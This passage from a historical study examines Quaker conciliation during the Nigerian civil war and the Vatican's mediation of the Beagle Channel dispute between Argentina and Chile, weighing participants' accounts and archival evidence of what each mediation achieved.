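Two other Quaker missions preceded the Nigerian one or overlapped with it. From 1962 to 1973, Quaker representatives in Berlin regularly crossed the Wall, explaining each German state to the other and encouraging people on both sides who wanted better relations. C. H. Mike Yarrow, who ran the AFSC's international division for most of those years, wrote about the mission in a 1978 book. In his review of the book, published in *Two Reviews*, the philosopher James Moulder explains that Yarrow drew on an analysis by Roland Warren, who compared hostile societies to neurotic patients. In Warren's analysis, each society blames its own failings on the enemy and retreats into fantasy, until the two no longer agree on enough facts to bargain. Quakers in the World credits the Berlin team with easing some tensions, though this is hard to check.

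The second mission followed the 1965 war between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. British Quakers set up the India-Pakistan Advisory Group to guide it, and American Quakers set up the Pakistan-India Advisory Group. The committees suggested whom to see and what to raise. Williams and Williams, who did similar work in Northern Ireland and Uganda, write in *Being in the Middle by Being at the Edge* (1994) that most Quaker mediators think people trust them partly because of the wider body behind them.

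The team's report on India and Pakistan is the clearest example of balanced partiality, Yarrow's name for the Quaker approach. One section set out the Pakistani view and another the Indian view, each with the facts and judgments that an insider would give. Readers in each country were satisfied with the account of their own side but had grave doubts about the other. A neutral summary would probably have annoyed both. The two-sided report let each government read its rival's case in a form the rival accepted, although it did not establish which of the conflicting claims were true. The mission did not resolve the Kashmir dispute, but all the parties thought it useful, according to Global Peace Warriors' *Adam Curle (1916-2006)*.

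Curle, a member of that team, was a British psychologist who directed a centre for education and development at Harvard and became the main theorist of this kind of work. He wrote that a go-between's task is to "reassure, unravel, explain and interpret", but not to advise. The aim is to change how each side sees its opponent, itself and the conflict. He later divided the work into four parts: improving communication, supplying information, befriending the parties, and encouraging them to negotiate (Woodhouse 2010, *Adam Curle*).

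This work rested on Curle's theory that the issues dividing people were relatively easy to settle, but that fear and false beliefs about the enemy kept wars going. Once fighting starts, neither side can soften its position without looking weak. If he was right, a patient listener with no power could do a great deal. The Nigerian civil war was a hard test of the theory.

### Reaching Gowon and Ojukwu

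Nigeria became independent in 1960 with three rival regions, each dominated by a different ethnic group. Two military coups in 1966 ended civilian rule. That autumn mobs and soldiers in the mainly Muslim north killed an estimated 6,000 to 8,000 people from the mainly Christian east, many of them Igbo, and about 1.5 million easterners fled home. The east's military governor, Emeka Ojukwu, had never accepted the authority of the new head of state, Yakubu Gowon. On 30 May 1967 he declared the region independent as Biafra, and fighting began in July.

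The war lasted thirty months. *Religion, the Missing Dimension of Statecraft* (Sampson and Kraybill, 1994) gives an estimate of 600,000 deaths from battle and starvation. Cynthia Sampson wrote the book's chapter on Nigeria, drawing heavily on Yarrow's book and on her interviews in the early 1990s with many of the surviving participants, including Gowon and Ojukwu.

Curle, John Volkmar and Walter Martin carried out the Quaker effort. Volkmar ran the AFSC's West African seminars from Lomé, in Togo. Martin had spent ten years in Kenya before joining the Quaker office at the United Nations. In January 1967, before the war, Martin took Curle to see Joseph Iyalla, Nigeria's deputy representative at the United Nations and the first Nigerian to have attended a Quaker conference for diplomats. Iyalla encouraged Curle to make private enquiries on a coming business trip. That spring Curle and Volkmar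 spent four weeks touring every region of Nigeria, and in the east they met Ojukwu and most of the people who later negotiated for Biafra.

When war came, the Quakers first deferred to a committee of six African heads of state set up by the Organization of African Unity (OAU). The committee called on Biafra to give up secession, so it could hardly mediate. One of its members, President Hamani Diori of Niger, then suggested to Volkmar that the Quakers might arrange a secret meeting of lower-level officials.

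Getting to Gowon still took some luck. Curle and Volkmar wrote to his principal secretary, Hamzat Ahmadu, a former guest at a Quaker seminar, but nothing came of it. Edwin Ogbu, a senior official in foreign affairs, got them in. A Quaker woman had found Ogbu a summer job in 1948, when he was a student in Florida, and he told Sampson he felt he should do his best for them.

Gowon received them on 3 February 1968. He doubted that a meeting would work, since so many attempts had failed, but he let them go to Biafra and asked them to report back. He warned that he couldn't guarantee their safety, because his gunners fired on any aircraft that might be carrying arms. Over the rest of the war the Quakers, travelling in pairs, went into Biafra four times and saw Ojukwu twice. They met federal officials eight times, and six of those meetings included Gowon.

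The Quakers could do this because they held no official post. Gowon refused to let the OAU committee or Arnold Smith, the Secretary-General of the Commonwealth, visit Biafra, because an official visit would imply that Biafra was a state. Private visitors could go at their own risk. Religion also helped a little. Biafran propaganda had presented the war as one of Muslims against Christians, so Ahmadu made a point of listening to religious visitors. But federal officials distrusted the peace efforts of the Catholic Church and other Western churches, which were deeply involved in feeding Biafra. Ojukwu gave a similar reason for trusting the Quakers when he told Sampson that "no one could say that Biafra was their mission."

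### What they carried

In his first message, Gowon offered to halt his army's advance and bring in a third party to police the lines as soon as the two sides agreed a ceasefire. The Quakers later learned that this offer was new. Ojukwu agreed to secret talks without preconditions, according to Quakers in the World's *Mediation During the Nigerian Civil War 1967-70*, but Gowon did not believe he was sincere. At least five times during the war, one leader or the other asked the Quakers to carry a message. Otherwise, the Quakers told each side what they had seen and heard on the other, leaving out confidences and anything of military use. They never hid where they had been.

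Curle wrote that a conciliator is no "passive postman", and the Quakers went well beyond his rule against advising. Before the Commonwealth's peace talks at Kampala, Uganda, in May 1968, Martin spent long hours in London persuading the Biafran negotiators that Smith was impartial. At Kampala, Curle carried messages for Smith and gave all the parties a Quaker paper proposing a settlement. This was mediation, though on a small scale. Curle and his wife deliberately chose a hotel where no delegations were staying. Smith stayed in the Nigerians' hotel, which Curle thought was a mistake.

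The most important message came that August, during a second round of talks that Emperor Haile Selassie held in Addis Ababa under the OAU. The atmosphere was poor, and after about a week Curle and Volkmar decided to go to Lagos, the federal capital, to warn Gowon that they feared a federal victory would lead to guerrilla war. Just before they left, the chief Biafran negotiator, Eni Njoku, privately gave them terms that he said his government would accept but could not state openly for fear of looking weak. Biafra would give up its claim to sovereignty and be flexible about ceasefire lines, boundaries, peacekeepers and even its name. It still insisted on its own armed force and some international standing.

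They put this to Gowon on 14 August and suggested ways to meet the two remaining demands. As they left his headquarters, senior field commanders were arriving for a meeting. The Quakers later learned that their report had started an argument in the government over whether the concessions meant anything. Two days after they delivered it, officials told Volkmar that the army would push on into the Igbo heartland.

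Sampson and Kraybill think the offer might have led to a breakthrough in better circumstances, but there are reasons to doubt this. Ojukwu had opened the Addis Ababa talks with a two-hour speech that tied his people's survival to sovereignty, and then left. The Quakers could faithfully report what Njoku had told them, but they could not show that Ojukwu would honour it. Federal officers might also have seen little difference between a region that kept its own army and the one they were already fighting.

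### Relief and peace work

In the summer of 1968, the AFSC sent three Americans to study relief needs on both sides. They spent $105,000 on local food and medical supplies in federal territory and in Biafra. They told federal officials beforehand that they were going to Biafra, and reported to the commissioner for rehabilitation when they came back.

At this stage the peace work was helping the relief work. The American Friends Service Committee wrote that its relief operation had benefited from the confidence its private peacemaking had created, and that it was one of the few private agencies with federal permission to work. The following year the relief work helped the peace work. In January 1969 Quakers and Mennonites, members of another pacifist church, started a joint relief service under Kale Williams, which was running fifteen sick bays and an improvised hospital by the end of the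 war. Quakers in the World says that this role got Williams access to the Biafran leaders. It also kept him in contact with the federal side. In the autumn Ahmadu told Williams he would be glad to talk if Volkmar thought it useful to sound out both sides again, and nine days later Volkmar and Curle were back in Lagos.

Relief work could as easily damage an agency's reputation. David Scanlon, one of the three Americans, flew to the south-east in a leased plane with Red Cross markings. He reported that such planes carried food for the ICRC three days a week and, with the symbols painted out, arms for the federal army on the other days. Food and weapons both reached the Biafran side by air, so Gowon's gunners treated every flight as suspect.

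### Complaining about the bombing

Curle (1981) wrote in *Reconciliation and mediation* that he would "never presume to criticise" people for how they responded to a situation he did not share. He thought violence was neither effective nor moral, and that his job was to help people find a substitute for it. The bombing of Biafran hospitals and markets made this position hard to maintain.

Curle and Martin told Gowon about the bombing after one of their visits. Gowon was shocked and saddened, but said it might serve a good purpose if it taught the rebels that rebellion did not pay. Curle replied that it had done the opposite, because people now believed the charge that Nigeria meant to exterminate the Igbo and thought they might as well fight on as wait for a massacre. A month later Volkmar and Martin raised the subject again. This time Gowon said he had given strict orders to bomb only military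 installations, and that perhaps he should reissue them.

The Quakers kept their access, probably because they complained in private and had taken risks to see the damage for themselves. Curle also appealed to Gowon's own interest in ending the rebellion, which made the complaint useful to Gowon. Sampson and Kraybill do not report that the bombing slackened, so it is unclear whether the complaint saved any lives.

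In Biafra the Quakers explained that the pilots were inexperienced and had not meant to hit civilians. Few people believed them. The Quakers could not inspect the air force's orders, so they were vouching for Gowon based on having met him. Sampson and Kraybill instead credit a team of observers from Canada, Sweden, Poland and Britain with weakening the charge of genocide. Gowon invited the observers in August 1968 to investigate his troops' conduct, and they spent sixteen months in Igbo areas and filed many reports. By the end of the war the charge had little credibility. Governments had supplied the observers, whose job, unlike the Quakers', was to report what they found.

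Another theme of the Quakers' talks in Biafra was that the Igbo could trust Gowon's offer of amnesty if they laid down their arms. Haldore Hanson, a Ford Foundation officer in Lagos who paid for most of their travel, remembered this as a key part of their message. The advice was humane and proved correct, but it was also what the stronger side wanted a starving enemy to hear. Yarrow ended his book by asking whether conciliation can do harm when the two sides are very unequal. Moulder, writing for South Africans under apartheid, thought Yarrow was right to leave the question open.

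### Keeping quiet

After the Quakers' first wartime visit to Biafra, federal officials tested the group's discretion by listening to Biafran radio for any mention of it. Ojukwu liked to use foreign visitors for propaganda. When a delegation from the World Council of Churches arrived in March 1968, his government received its members as official guests and pressed them into a television interview. The federal officials heard no mention of the Quakers and concluded that Biafra was serious about using the channel. The silence was better evidence than a private assurance from Ojukwu, because he had passed up a chance for publicity.

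In September 1968 Biafran leaders in Europe approached Lord Shepherd, a British minister, about negotiating within a united Nigeria. Unlike the Quakers, he went public, announcing that Biafra was ready to talk of surrender, which infuriated the Biafrans and ended the contact. Ahmadu contrasted the Quakers with people who came for results or publicity and said that "they just wanted to do the job."

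The Quakers were less careful when they backed other people's initiatives. They sponsored an attempt by Roger Fisher, a Harvard professor, to arrange a truce, and one by the American congressman Charles Diggs to open a new airstrip for relief. Both failed, and after the war some Nigerian officials privately criticised the Quakers for helping men whose neutrality the officials doubted.

This discretion makes the results hard to judge. The AFSC's 1968 papers describe "privacy and lack of reporting" as central to the work and say that this limits the documentation they can offer.

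### Did it help?

The Quakers never brought the two leaderships together, and no other go-between managed to end the war, though many tried, including at least sixteen African leaders. The two sides disagreed about terms as well as about each other's intentions. Gowon wanted Biafra to renounce secession first, while Ojukwu wanted a ceasefire first and would renounce secession only when everything else was settled. Recognition by four African states, and then French arms, gave Ojukwu a reason to hold on. He told an interviewer after the war that in December 1969, a month before the end, he still believed he could force a political settlement. Smith thought that Ojukwu agreed to talks to look reasonable and then wrecked them. At Kampala the chief Biafran delegate ended the negotiations with an uncompromising speech that Ojukwu's headquarters had drafted before the talks began.

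Gowon and Ojukwu had known each other since military college, and each had a fairly accurate idea of what the other wanted. This counts against Curle's view that the issues are easy once people see each other clearly. Curle himself came to doubt the method in the 1990s, after working with a peace centre in Croatia. According to Woodhouse, he concluded that neutral outsiders were not powerful enough in such wars and turned to supporting local peacemakers.

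The Quakers' best-attested achievement was a small one, persuading Biafra to attend the peace conferences. Ignatius Kogbara, who represented Biafra in London, credited them with this, and Smith, who convened the Kampala talks, separately said much the same. Their agreement makes the claim somewhat more credible because they had different roles in the talks.

Quakers in the World makes a larger claim, that the Quakers helped make possible the reconciliation after Biafra's surrender in January 1970. Many people had expected a bloodbath, and Smith was worried enough to telephone Curle and ask him to go back to Nigeria at once. Instead, Gowon declared that there were "no victors, no vanquished", the army kept its discipline, and former Biafrans returned to federal jobs within days. Curle spoke of an "almost miraculous mood of reconciliation".

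The evidence that the Quakers helped is mostly the opinion of participants. Smith believed they had strengthened Gowon against colleagues who wanted revenge and an occupation of the Igbo heartland. Volkmar thought Gowon's respect for them had made his conciliatory instincts seem more legitimate. Kogbara said they had helped some Biafrans feel sympathy for the other side. Allison Ayida, a federal official who sat on every Nigerian negotiating team, recalled that they had helped identify Biafrans who would work for a lasting peace, though he thought their most useful service was filling a gap in communication. Sampson collected these views more than twenty years after the war, when several of the Biafrans who had dealt most with the Quakers were dead. The Nigerian historian Faseke also thinks it very likely that the Quakers helped, but his *Quaker mission in the Nigerian civil war and Ephraim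 Isaac's mediation* (2019) relies largely on Sampson's chapter.

Gowon himself is a simpler explanation for most of what happened. He was a devout Christian whose father had been an evangelist, and the room where his military council met displayed a prayer he had written, asking that love guide the council's decisions. Ahmadu, who worked beside him throughout, said that Gowon, almost alone in his government, saw the Biafrans as misguided brothers from beginning to end. Gowon blamed the war on Ojukwu and a small circle around him. Ojukwu flew out of Biafra on 10 January 1970 and his army gave up two days later, which left Gowon with a beaten and hungry population he had never considered the enemy.

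## The Vatican and the Beagle Channel dispute, 1978 to 1984

In 1978 the military governments of Argentina and Chile were about to fight over islands near the southern tip of South America. John Paul II's envoy persuaded them to hold off, and Vatican diplomats then spent almost six years helping them reach a treaty. The two governments found the Pope much harder to disregard than Gowon and Ojukwu had found the Quakers ten years earlier. The mediation is unusually well documented. *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute*, by Laudy, draws on interviews with negotiators from both countries, and historians have since read the American and Brazilian telegrams.

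### Three islands and the sea around them

The islands of Picton, Nueva and Lennox lie at the eastern mouth of the Beagle Channel. In the CIA's *Research Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, written in late 1978, analysts counted no more than a dozen or so residents, all Chilean, and thought the islands' gold had run out long before. An 1881 boundary treaty gave Chile every island south of the channel as far as Cape Horn and gave Argentina those in the Atlantic east of Tierra del Fuego, but it did not specify where the channel ended. Chile held that the channel ran east past the three islands, which would put them south of it. Argentina held that it turned south before reaching them, which would leave them in the Atlantic.

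This mattered little while a state controlled only three miles of sea off its coast. By the 1970s governments were coming to accept territorial waters of twelve miles and control over resources out to 200 miles, so whoever owned the islands might also own a large part of the South Atlantic. Both countries hoped for oil and fish there. CIA analysts were less hopeful, because the seabed east of Nueva drops to great depths after about 15 miles and Argentina's continental shelf further north looked far more promising.

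Argentina also worried about access to Ushuaia, its port on the north shore of the channel, which was the base for its southern fishing fleet and Antarctic expeditions. In 1977 Chile drew a line around the outer edge of the archipelago down to Cape Horn and declared everything inside it internal waters, where Argentine ships would need Chile's permission to sail. The two countries also claimed overlapping parts of Antarctica, and each thought its islands strengthened its claim.

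Argentina cared less about the three islands than about keeping Chile out of the Atlantic. It argued that an 1893 protocol made Chile a Pacific power and Argentina an Atlantic one, with the meridian through Cape Horn as the dividing line. Chileans replied that the protocol had settled claims to Patagonia and applied only further north, where the Andes form the border.

### An award that Argentina would not accept

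In 1971 the two governments agreed to binding arbitration under the British Crown. Five judges from the International Court of Justice heard the case, and the Crown could approve or reject their decision but not alter it. The award, announced on 2 May 1977, drew the border roughly down the middle of the channel and gave all three islands to Chile. The parties had nine months to carry it out.

Three days later Argentina sent an admiral to Santiago to propose talks on what the award meant for the sea. In December he returned with an offer. Argentina would apparently concede the three islands if Chile agreed to joint ownership of three others further south, Evout, Barnevelt and Cape Horn Island, which had not been part of the arbitration. Chile considered these unquestionably its own and refused. On 25 January 1978 Argentina declared the award void, partly on the ground that the judges had included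 provisions on the Straits of Magellan, which they had not been asked to consider.

Chile now had a legal victory that it could not enforce, and Argentina had the stronger armed forces but a poor legal case. So Chile kept proposing to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, while Argentina wanted a political bargain. After direct talks ended in early November, Argentina unofficially told Chile that it would treat an appeal to the court as a cause for war. Both countries mobilised. Chile then suggested mediation, and Argentina accepted. A mediator could consider the law without having to apply it, which gave each government part of what it wanted.

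### Two tests for a mediator

Hernán Cubillos, Chile's foreign minister, told Laudy that the mediator had to be powerful enough for its suggestions to carry weight. By power he meant "influence, moral power, political power, economic power". Chile feared that Argentina would ignore a weak mediator's proposals or simply attack. Cubillos also wanted a mediator that respected international law, because Chile had an award in its favour. The Vatican was first on his list of five acceptable candidates.

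Argentina asked for a neutral mediator, by which it meant one willing to start afresh without regard to the award. It also wanted the mediator to keep to the issues both parties submitted. Its candidates included the king of Spain, the queen of England, the United Nations, Henry Kissinger and the Pope.

Chile wanted a mediator who would respect the award, and Argentina wanted one who would set it aside. Taken literally, the two tests were incompatible. The Holy See could pass both because it had taken no part in the arbitration and had no interest in the islands. It also had moral authority in two overwhelmingly Catholic countries. Neither government had to give up its view of the award to accept the Pope as mediator.

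Few of the other possible mediators wanted the job, as Cortés Díaz (2022) shows from American telegrams in *La diplomacia multilateral de Estados Unidos durante el conflicto del Beagle*. President Jimmy Carter's administration was at odds with both regimes over human rights, and some of its officials feared that the generals would use a mediation to make Carter drop the subject. Britain had issued the award and had its own quarrel with Argentina over the Falkland Islands. A Spanish official called the king's candidacy an invention of the press. Colombia thought that Chile was legally in the right but didn't want to be seen helping its dictator, Augusto Pinochet.

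The Vatican was reluctant as well. Its ambassador in Buenos Aires, the nuncio Pio Laghi, told the Americans that the Pope would not mediate unless both sides asked him, though he might do so without a joint request if war was imminent. Vatican officials also refused any mediation limited by vague preconditions.

Participants still disagree about whether anyone else could have done what the Vatican did. Cubillos thought that any of several countries, including Switzerland, would have had enough influence. Francisco Orrego, a law professor on the Chilean team, thought that no other country had the authority to restrain Argentina, and Dante Caputo, who became Argentina's foreign minister in 1983, agreed with him. The events of December 1978 give their view some support, because Argentina's commanders were still preparing to invade after warnings from Washington, Bonn and Brasília. But those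 warnings may have made the commanders more willing to accept the Pope's offer.

### December 1978

The foreign ministers met in Buenos Aires on 12 December to choose a mediator. Around the time of the meeting, both governments received *Message of His Holiness John Paul II to the Presidents* (1978), in which the Pope assured them that dialogue "does not prejudice rights". Cubillos and his Argentine counterpart, Carlos Washington Pastor, agreed on the Pope within minutes. Later that day, while the Chileans were preparing the documents, Pastor telephoned to say that the junta, the military commanders who held the real power, had stripped President Jorge Videla of his authority after he approved the choice.

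*A crise do Beagle revisitada, 1978* (Avila and Arraes, 2022), which draws on Brazilian archives, gives a different reason for the failure. They report that Argentina demanded that Chile accept the division of the oceans before the mediation began, and that Chile refused to limit the mediator in advance. The two accounts are consistent if the junta imposed this condition when it overruled Videla. In a communiqué the next day, Argentina said that both countries had accepted the Holy See as mediator but disagreed about the scope of its task.

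After the meeting, General Roberto Viola, the head of the Argentine army, told the American ambassador, Raúl Castro, that Argentina would take no military action for 72 hours. On 14 December, Brazil publicly appealed to both countries to keep talking. On the 15th, Carter wrote to both presidents that the United States would speak out against any aggression. By the 16th, an Argentine cardinal, Raúl Primatesta, had seen Pope John Paul II on Videla's behalf. He found the Pope willing to mediate but inclined to wait until people had calmed down.

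Early on 19 December the head of the Chilean navy, Admiral José Toribio Merino, warned his southern fleet to expect an attack at dawn. He later ordered it to "attack and destroy" any enemy ship in Chilean waters. An Argentine force was approaching the islands, and Avila and Arraes write that bad weather put off a battle expected that evening. At about this time George Landau, the American ambassador in Santiago, passed intelligence about the invasion to the Vatican. Laghi had already reported the plan, but the Pope had apparently decided to wait until after Christmas because he did not expect an attack before then. Laudy thinks that Landau's information may have led the Vatican to act a few critical days sooner.

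On the morning of the 21st Viola told Castro that Argentina's only remaining option was military action, and asked for American help in explaining this to other countries. Castro replied that word might still come from the Pope that day. The U.S. State Department replied, in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Argentina*, that the United States would regard even the occupation of uninhabited islands as aggression. Castro could not reach Viola, so he gave the message to an aide.

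That same day Agostino Casaroli, the Vatican's senior diplomat, called in the Argentine and Chilean ambassadors and offered to send a papal envoy. According to the American telegrams, Argentina accepted by 8.15 p.m. and Chile 15 minutes later, although Avila and Arraes say Chile accepted first. Cubillos still feared that Argentina's junta could not control its hardliners, so Chile also went to the Organization of American States. On the 22nd most of its members agreed to wait and see what the Pope could do.

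Accounts of the next two days conflict. Laudy cites one report that Argentina had set the invasion for 22 December, that bad weather delayed it by 24 hours, and that the Pope contacted both governments on the morning of the 23rd. That last date must be wrong, because the Pope told the cardinals on the 22nd that he had made his offer the day before and that both governments had accepted it by evening (*Address of His Holiness John Paul II to the Sacred College*, 1978). Lattanzio (2021), in *La mediación dentro de los métodos de solución de controversia*, also dates the planned invasion and the Pope's announcement to the 22nd. If these dates are right, the weather probably mattered most on the 19th, when it kept the fleets apart long enough for the Vatican to act.

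### Samoré crosses the Andes

The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré, landed in Buenos Aires on 26 December and told reporters that he was offering his good offices, not acting as an arbiter or mediator. NZPA-Reuter's *Vatican in bid to end Beagle row* reports that the two sides understood his role differently. Argentine officials saw his mission only as a way of easing tension, and observers in Buenos Aires took his modest description of it as a concession to Argentina. In Santiago, Cubillos welcomed the visit as the beginning of a mediation, a difference Samoré did not yet need to settle.

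Samoré spent his first week asking questions. He crossed the Andes four times and took care to give each government about equal time. Cubillos recalled that after their first meeting there was little of substance left to discuss in Chile, but Samoré kept coming and saw Pinochet as often as Videla. He also used the press to urge restraint and occasionally to scold both governments for their stubbornness.

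The remaining dispute was about procedure. Chile wanted a papal mediation with no restrictions. Argentina wanted the mediator to treat the award as void, keep to an agreed list of topics, and accept the division of the oceans at Cape Horn. Samoré carried proposals back and forth and eventually began drafting his own. On 29 December the Brazilian ambassador in Santiago wrote that after so much preparation for war, fighting one would seem the most logical thing. The junta agreed to mediation on 5 January 1979.

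Samoré had kept troop withdrawal out of these talks. He thought the mediation could not survive with both armies still at the border, but feared that Argentine hardliners would reject the whole agreement if he raised the matter. So when the two foreign ministers arrived in Montevideo on 8 January to sign, he showed them an extra page they had not seen. In it they promised not to use force, to return gradually to the military situation of early 1977, and to avoid any step that might damage relations. The Argentines deliberated for some time and signed. Samoré had taken a considerable risk, since surprising the parties could have lost him their trust, but it would have been awkward for Argentina to walk out of a peace ceremony over a request from the Pope's envoy not to use force.

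The text of the *Act of Montevideo* (United Nations, 1979) shows how he got around the preconditions. The two governments asked the Holy See to guide their negotiations. They promised not to object if it put forward ideas and to consider whatever it suggested, but they did not promise to accept anything. The Act does not mention the 1977 award or the division of the oceans, so Argentina had its fresh start and Chile had a mediation without conditions.

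The United Nations (1979) circulated the promise not to use force as a Security Council document, so any breach would have been public. But the ministers named nobody to check that the troops went home, so each country had to watch the other itself. In October 1980, Argentina held an exercise with more than 5,000 troops, some within 20 miles of the Chilean border.

### Separate rooms in Rome

The mediation itself opened at the Vatican on 4 May 1979. Samoré and his assistant, the Spanish priest Faustino Sainz Muñoz, first met each delegation separately, read its papers and questioned it at length, without pressing it to give way. Samoré set three rules: no concession would bind either country until both had signed a final treaty, his team would remove inflammatory language from proposals before passing them on, and everyone would keep the talks secret.

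These rules addressed the problem Fearon described, in which a government gains by hiding how far it is willing to go. A delegation could tell Samoré more than it would tell its opponent, because he would not pass it on without good reason. Laudy compares him to an escrow agent, who holds something valuable for two parties that do not trust each other. Orrego considered the questioning one of Samoré's most effective tools, although Laudy doubts that it hastened the settlement.

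Samoré also kept Antarctica out of the talks, because the rival claims there might have wrecked them. He left out the Straits of Magellan because the judges' remarks on the straits had been one of Argentina's reasons for rejecting the award. Early on, he told the Chileans not to raise the question of the sea. Orrego suspected that he told the Argentines not to raise the question of islands, so that each side would concentrate on the point where he hoped it would give way.

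Samoré started with the easier subjects, navigation and fishing, hoping that agreement there would make the rest less difficult, but it didn't help much. The delegations rarely met each other and achieved little when they did. In May 1980 he turned to the main questions and asked each side to draft a complete settlement. The two drafts were almost as far apart as ever, and his own did no better. After another failed round in September, he and the Pope considered suspending the mediation or making a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

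On 12 December 1980 John Paul II presented a proposal that his advisers had drawn up in secret. Chile would keep all the islands but have only a narrow strip of sea. Argentina would have jurisdiction over most of the surrounding ocean, navigation rights, and limited facilities on the islands. The two countries would share resources, research and environmental management in both zones, which the Vatican called the Sea of Peace.

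The Pope's proposal separated the land from the water. The judges of 1977 had to answer a legal question, and in law the sea goes with the coast, so whoever won the islands would also gain a claim to the ocean beyond them. As a mediator, the Pope was not bound by that rule. He could offer Chile the islands, which it would not surrender, and Argentina most of the sea, which was the main reason it had wanted the islands.

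Chile accepted within a month. *Beagle Channel Dispute* (1981), a digest of press reports in Keesing's Record of World Events, quotes Pinochet as admitting that the terms were not entirely satisfactory but citing the "moral force" of the Pope. Argentina asked for more time and in March 1981 sent the Vatican a list of serious objections. Under the terms, it would get no islands, and Chile would still have a foothold in the Atlantic. Keesing's calls this response a rejection, but Laudy points out that Argentina never formally refused. The junta disliked the terms intensely but preferred not to say no to the Pope, which kept the mediation alive.

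Orrego believed that the Vatican had honestly expected Argentina to accept, perhaps because one Argentine delegate had given it a false impression. General Ricardo Echeverry Boneo, who had led the Argentine team, insisted that he had told Samoré to take messages only from him. But Argentina often changed its senior negotiators, and even a careful mediator can mistake one person's opinion for a government's position. The junta was also divided. Most of the army and navy reportedly wanted to renegotiate everything, while the air force favoured accepting the result. The government put one retired general under house arrest for praising the Pope's proposal and took similar steps against another for demanding islands.

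Negotiators from both sides thought the sharing arrangements in the single proposal were probably unworkable, and Chile, having accepted the terms, refused to discuss changes. Echeverry Boneo thought several proposals would have encouraged more bargaining. Laudy replies that one plan with the Pope's full backing was harder to dismiss than a series of suggestions.

### The mini-mediations of 1981 and 1982

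In the next two years Samoré spent much of his time on crises outside the original mediation. On 25 April 1981 Chile arrested two Argentine officers as spies. Argentina, which was already holding several Chileans on similar charges, closed the border four days later and moved troops towards Mendoza, its province nearest Santiago. Samoré put the islands aside and used the same separate meetings to deal with the arrests. He also broke his own procedure by going straight to senior officials in both capitals.

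On 6 May the Pope asked both governments to cancel any measures that had harmed relations, and Argentina reopened the border two days later, according to Keesing's Record of World Events. Laudy writes that the reopening and the release of the prisoners followed an appeal John Paul II made while recovering from being shot. But he was shot on 13 May, five days after Keesing's date for the reopening, so Laudy may have merged two appeals. The crisis was over by the summer, but there had been no progress on the main dispute. That November Pinochet told an American envoy that he was worried by Argentina's rigidity and its "enormous military expenditures" (Walters, 1981, *Meeting With President Pinochet*).

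The second crisis concerned a 1972 treaty that let either country take a dispute to the International Court of Justice if direct talks failed. In January 1982 Argentina announced that it would let the treaty lapse at the end of the year. Chile then had to either go to court before the treaty lapsed, which Argentina had described as a cause for war, or lose the right to do so. Samoré again set aside the question of the islands, this time for about nine months. In September both countries accepted a papal proposal to extend the treaty for the Beagle dispute alone.

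During these talks the two delegation heads, Enrique Bernstein of Chile and Carlos Ortiz de Rozas of Argentina, began meeting informally. They were friends, and the Vatican encouraged the meetings. Participants disagree about how much the meetings achieved, but for the first time the delegations were regularly talking to each other.

### The Falklands, democracy and a treaty

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and Britain had defeated it by mid-June. The war and the mediation affected each other during the fighting. According to the U.S. Embassy in Rome's *The Falkland Islands–Beagle Channel Connection* (1982), Bernstein told an American diplomat that Argentina's foreign minister had asked for Chile's support on 1 April, the day before the landing. The embassy's *Beagle Channel Negotiations* (1982) reports that in June Chile's ambassador to the Holy See complained that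 Argentina had recently hardened its position.

Defeat left the junta too weak to sign anything. Samoré died in February 1983, and Ortiz de Rozas resigned the same month. The most useful work that year took place outside Rome. In July Santiago Benadava, a Chilean negotiator, was in The Hague on other business and met Julio Barberi, Argentina's ambassador there. They wrote an unofficial paper that simplified the Pope's plan. Argentina would give up its claim to islands and its facilities on Chilean soil. Chile would give up its share in the Argentine zone and accept a fairly narrow territorial sea. This removed the sharing, which neither side liked, but kept the principle that the land would be Chilean and the water mostly Argentine. Both governments agreed to negotiate on that basis.

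Raúl Alfonsín took office as Argentina's elected president on 10 December 1983, having promised to end the dispute. He also wanted to cut the military's budget and influence, which would be easier without a hostile border. The talks then moved quickly. New delegation heads met directly, mostly in South America, and by January 1984 the two countries had signed a declaration of peace and friendship. In April Casaroli, now a cardinal and Secretary of State, asked both sides for their final terms. On 11 June he gave them what he said was the Vatican's last proposal, and both accepted it.

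The treaty followed the outline from The Hague, with Chile keeping the islands and Argentina most of the sea. Experts worked out the exact boundary and the procedure for handling future disputes, with little help from the mediators. The negotiators also settled the issue of the Straits of Magellan, which they had brought back into the talks once they were getting on well, and added a clause leaving both countries' Antarctic claims untouched. Argentine voters approved the treaty in a non-binding referendum on 25 November 1984, and the foreign ministers signed it at the Vatican four days later.

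Some Chileans thought the delay had hurt their country. Oscar Pinochet de la Barra observes that the Pope's 1980 proposal already fell short of Chile's hopes, and asks how Chile fared once the treaty included Argentina's further demands. Still, the settlement has lasted. In a joint statement published by the Chilean Foreign Ministry (2018), the Chilean and Argentine foreign ministers credited it with laying the foundations of their countries' close relationship.

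### Did the mediation make the difference?

Laudy's evidence supports much of the sceptical view that the Vatican's five years of talks had no effect until Argentina lost the Falklands War and elected Raúl Alfonsín. In 1978 no agreement could have satisfied both governments. Chile would have gone to the International Court of Justice, knowing that this probably meant war, rather than give up an island, and Argentina would have invaded rather than accept a settlement that gave it none. Argentine negotiators told Laudy that no agreement was possible before Alfonsín. Marcelo Delpech, Alfonsín's chief negotiator, thought that keeping the delegations apart had stopped them from developing their own channels, but even he doubted that a different method would have produced an earlier settlement.

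Somebody had to keep the two countries from fighting until Argentina changed. Every negotiator Laudy interviewed believed that they would have gone to war in the southern summer of 1978–79 if the Vatican had not stepped in. Benedict XVI, in *Letter of His Holiness Benedict XVI*, wrote that his predecessor's decision had "providentially halted the war". All of them had reason to think well of the mediation, and Benedict led the institution that had mediated. But Viola's remarks on the morning of 21 December are recorded in a telegram from that day, and his government had accepted the envoy by the evening.

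American pressure also helped prevent war. By mid-December, officials in Washington thought the Argentine hardliners had gone too far and the government was looking for a way to avoid war without humiliation. Threats from Washington could make an invasion less attractive, but a general who gave in to them would look weak. Giving in to the Pope was easier to explain to junior officers and to a Catholic public.

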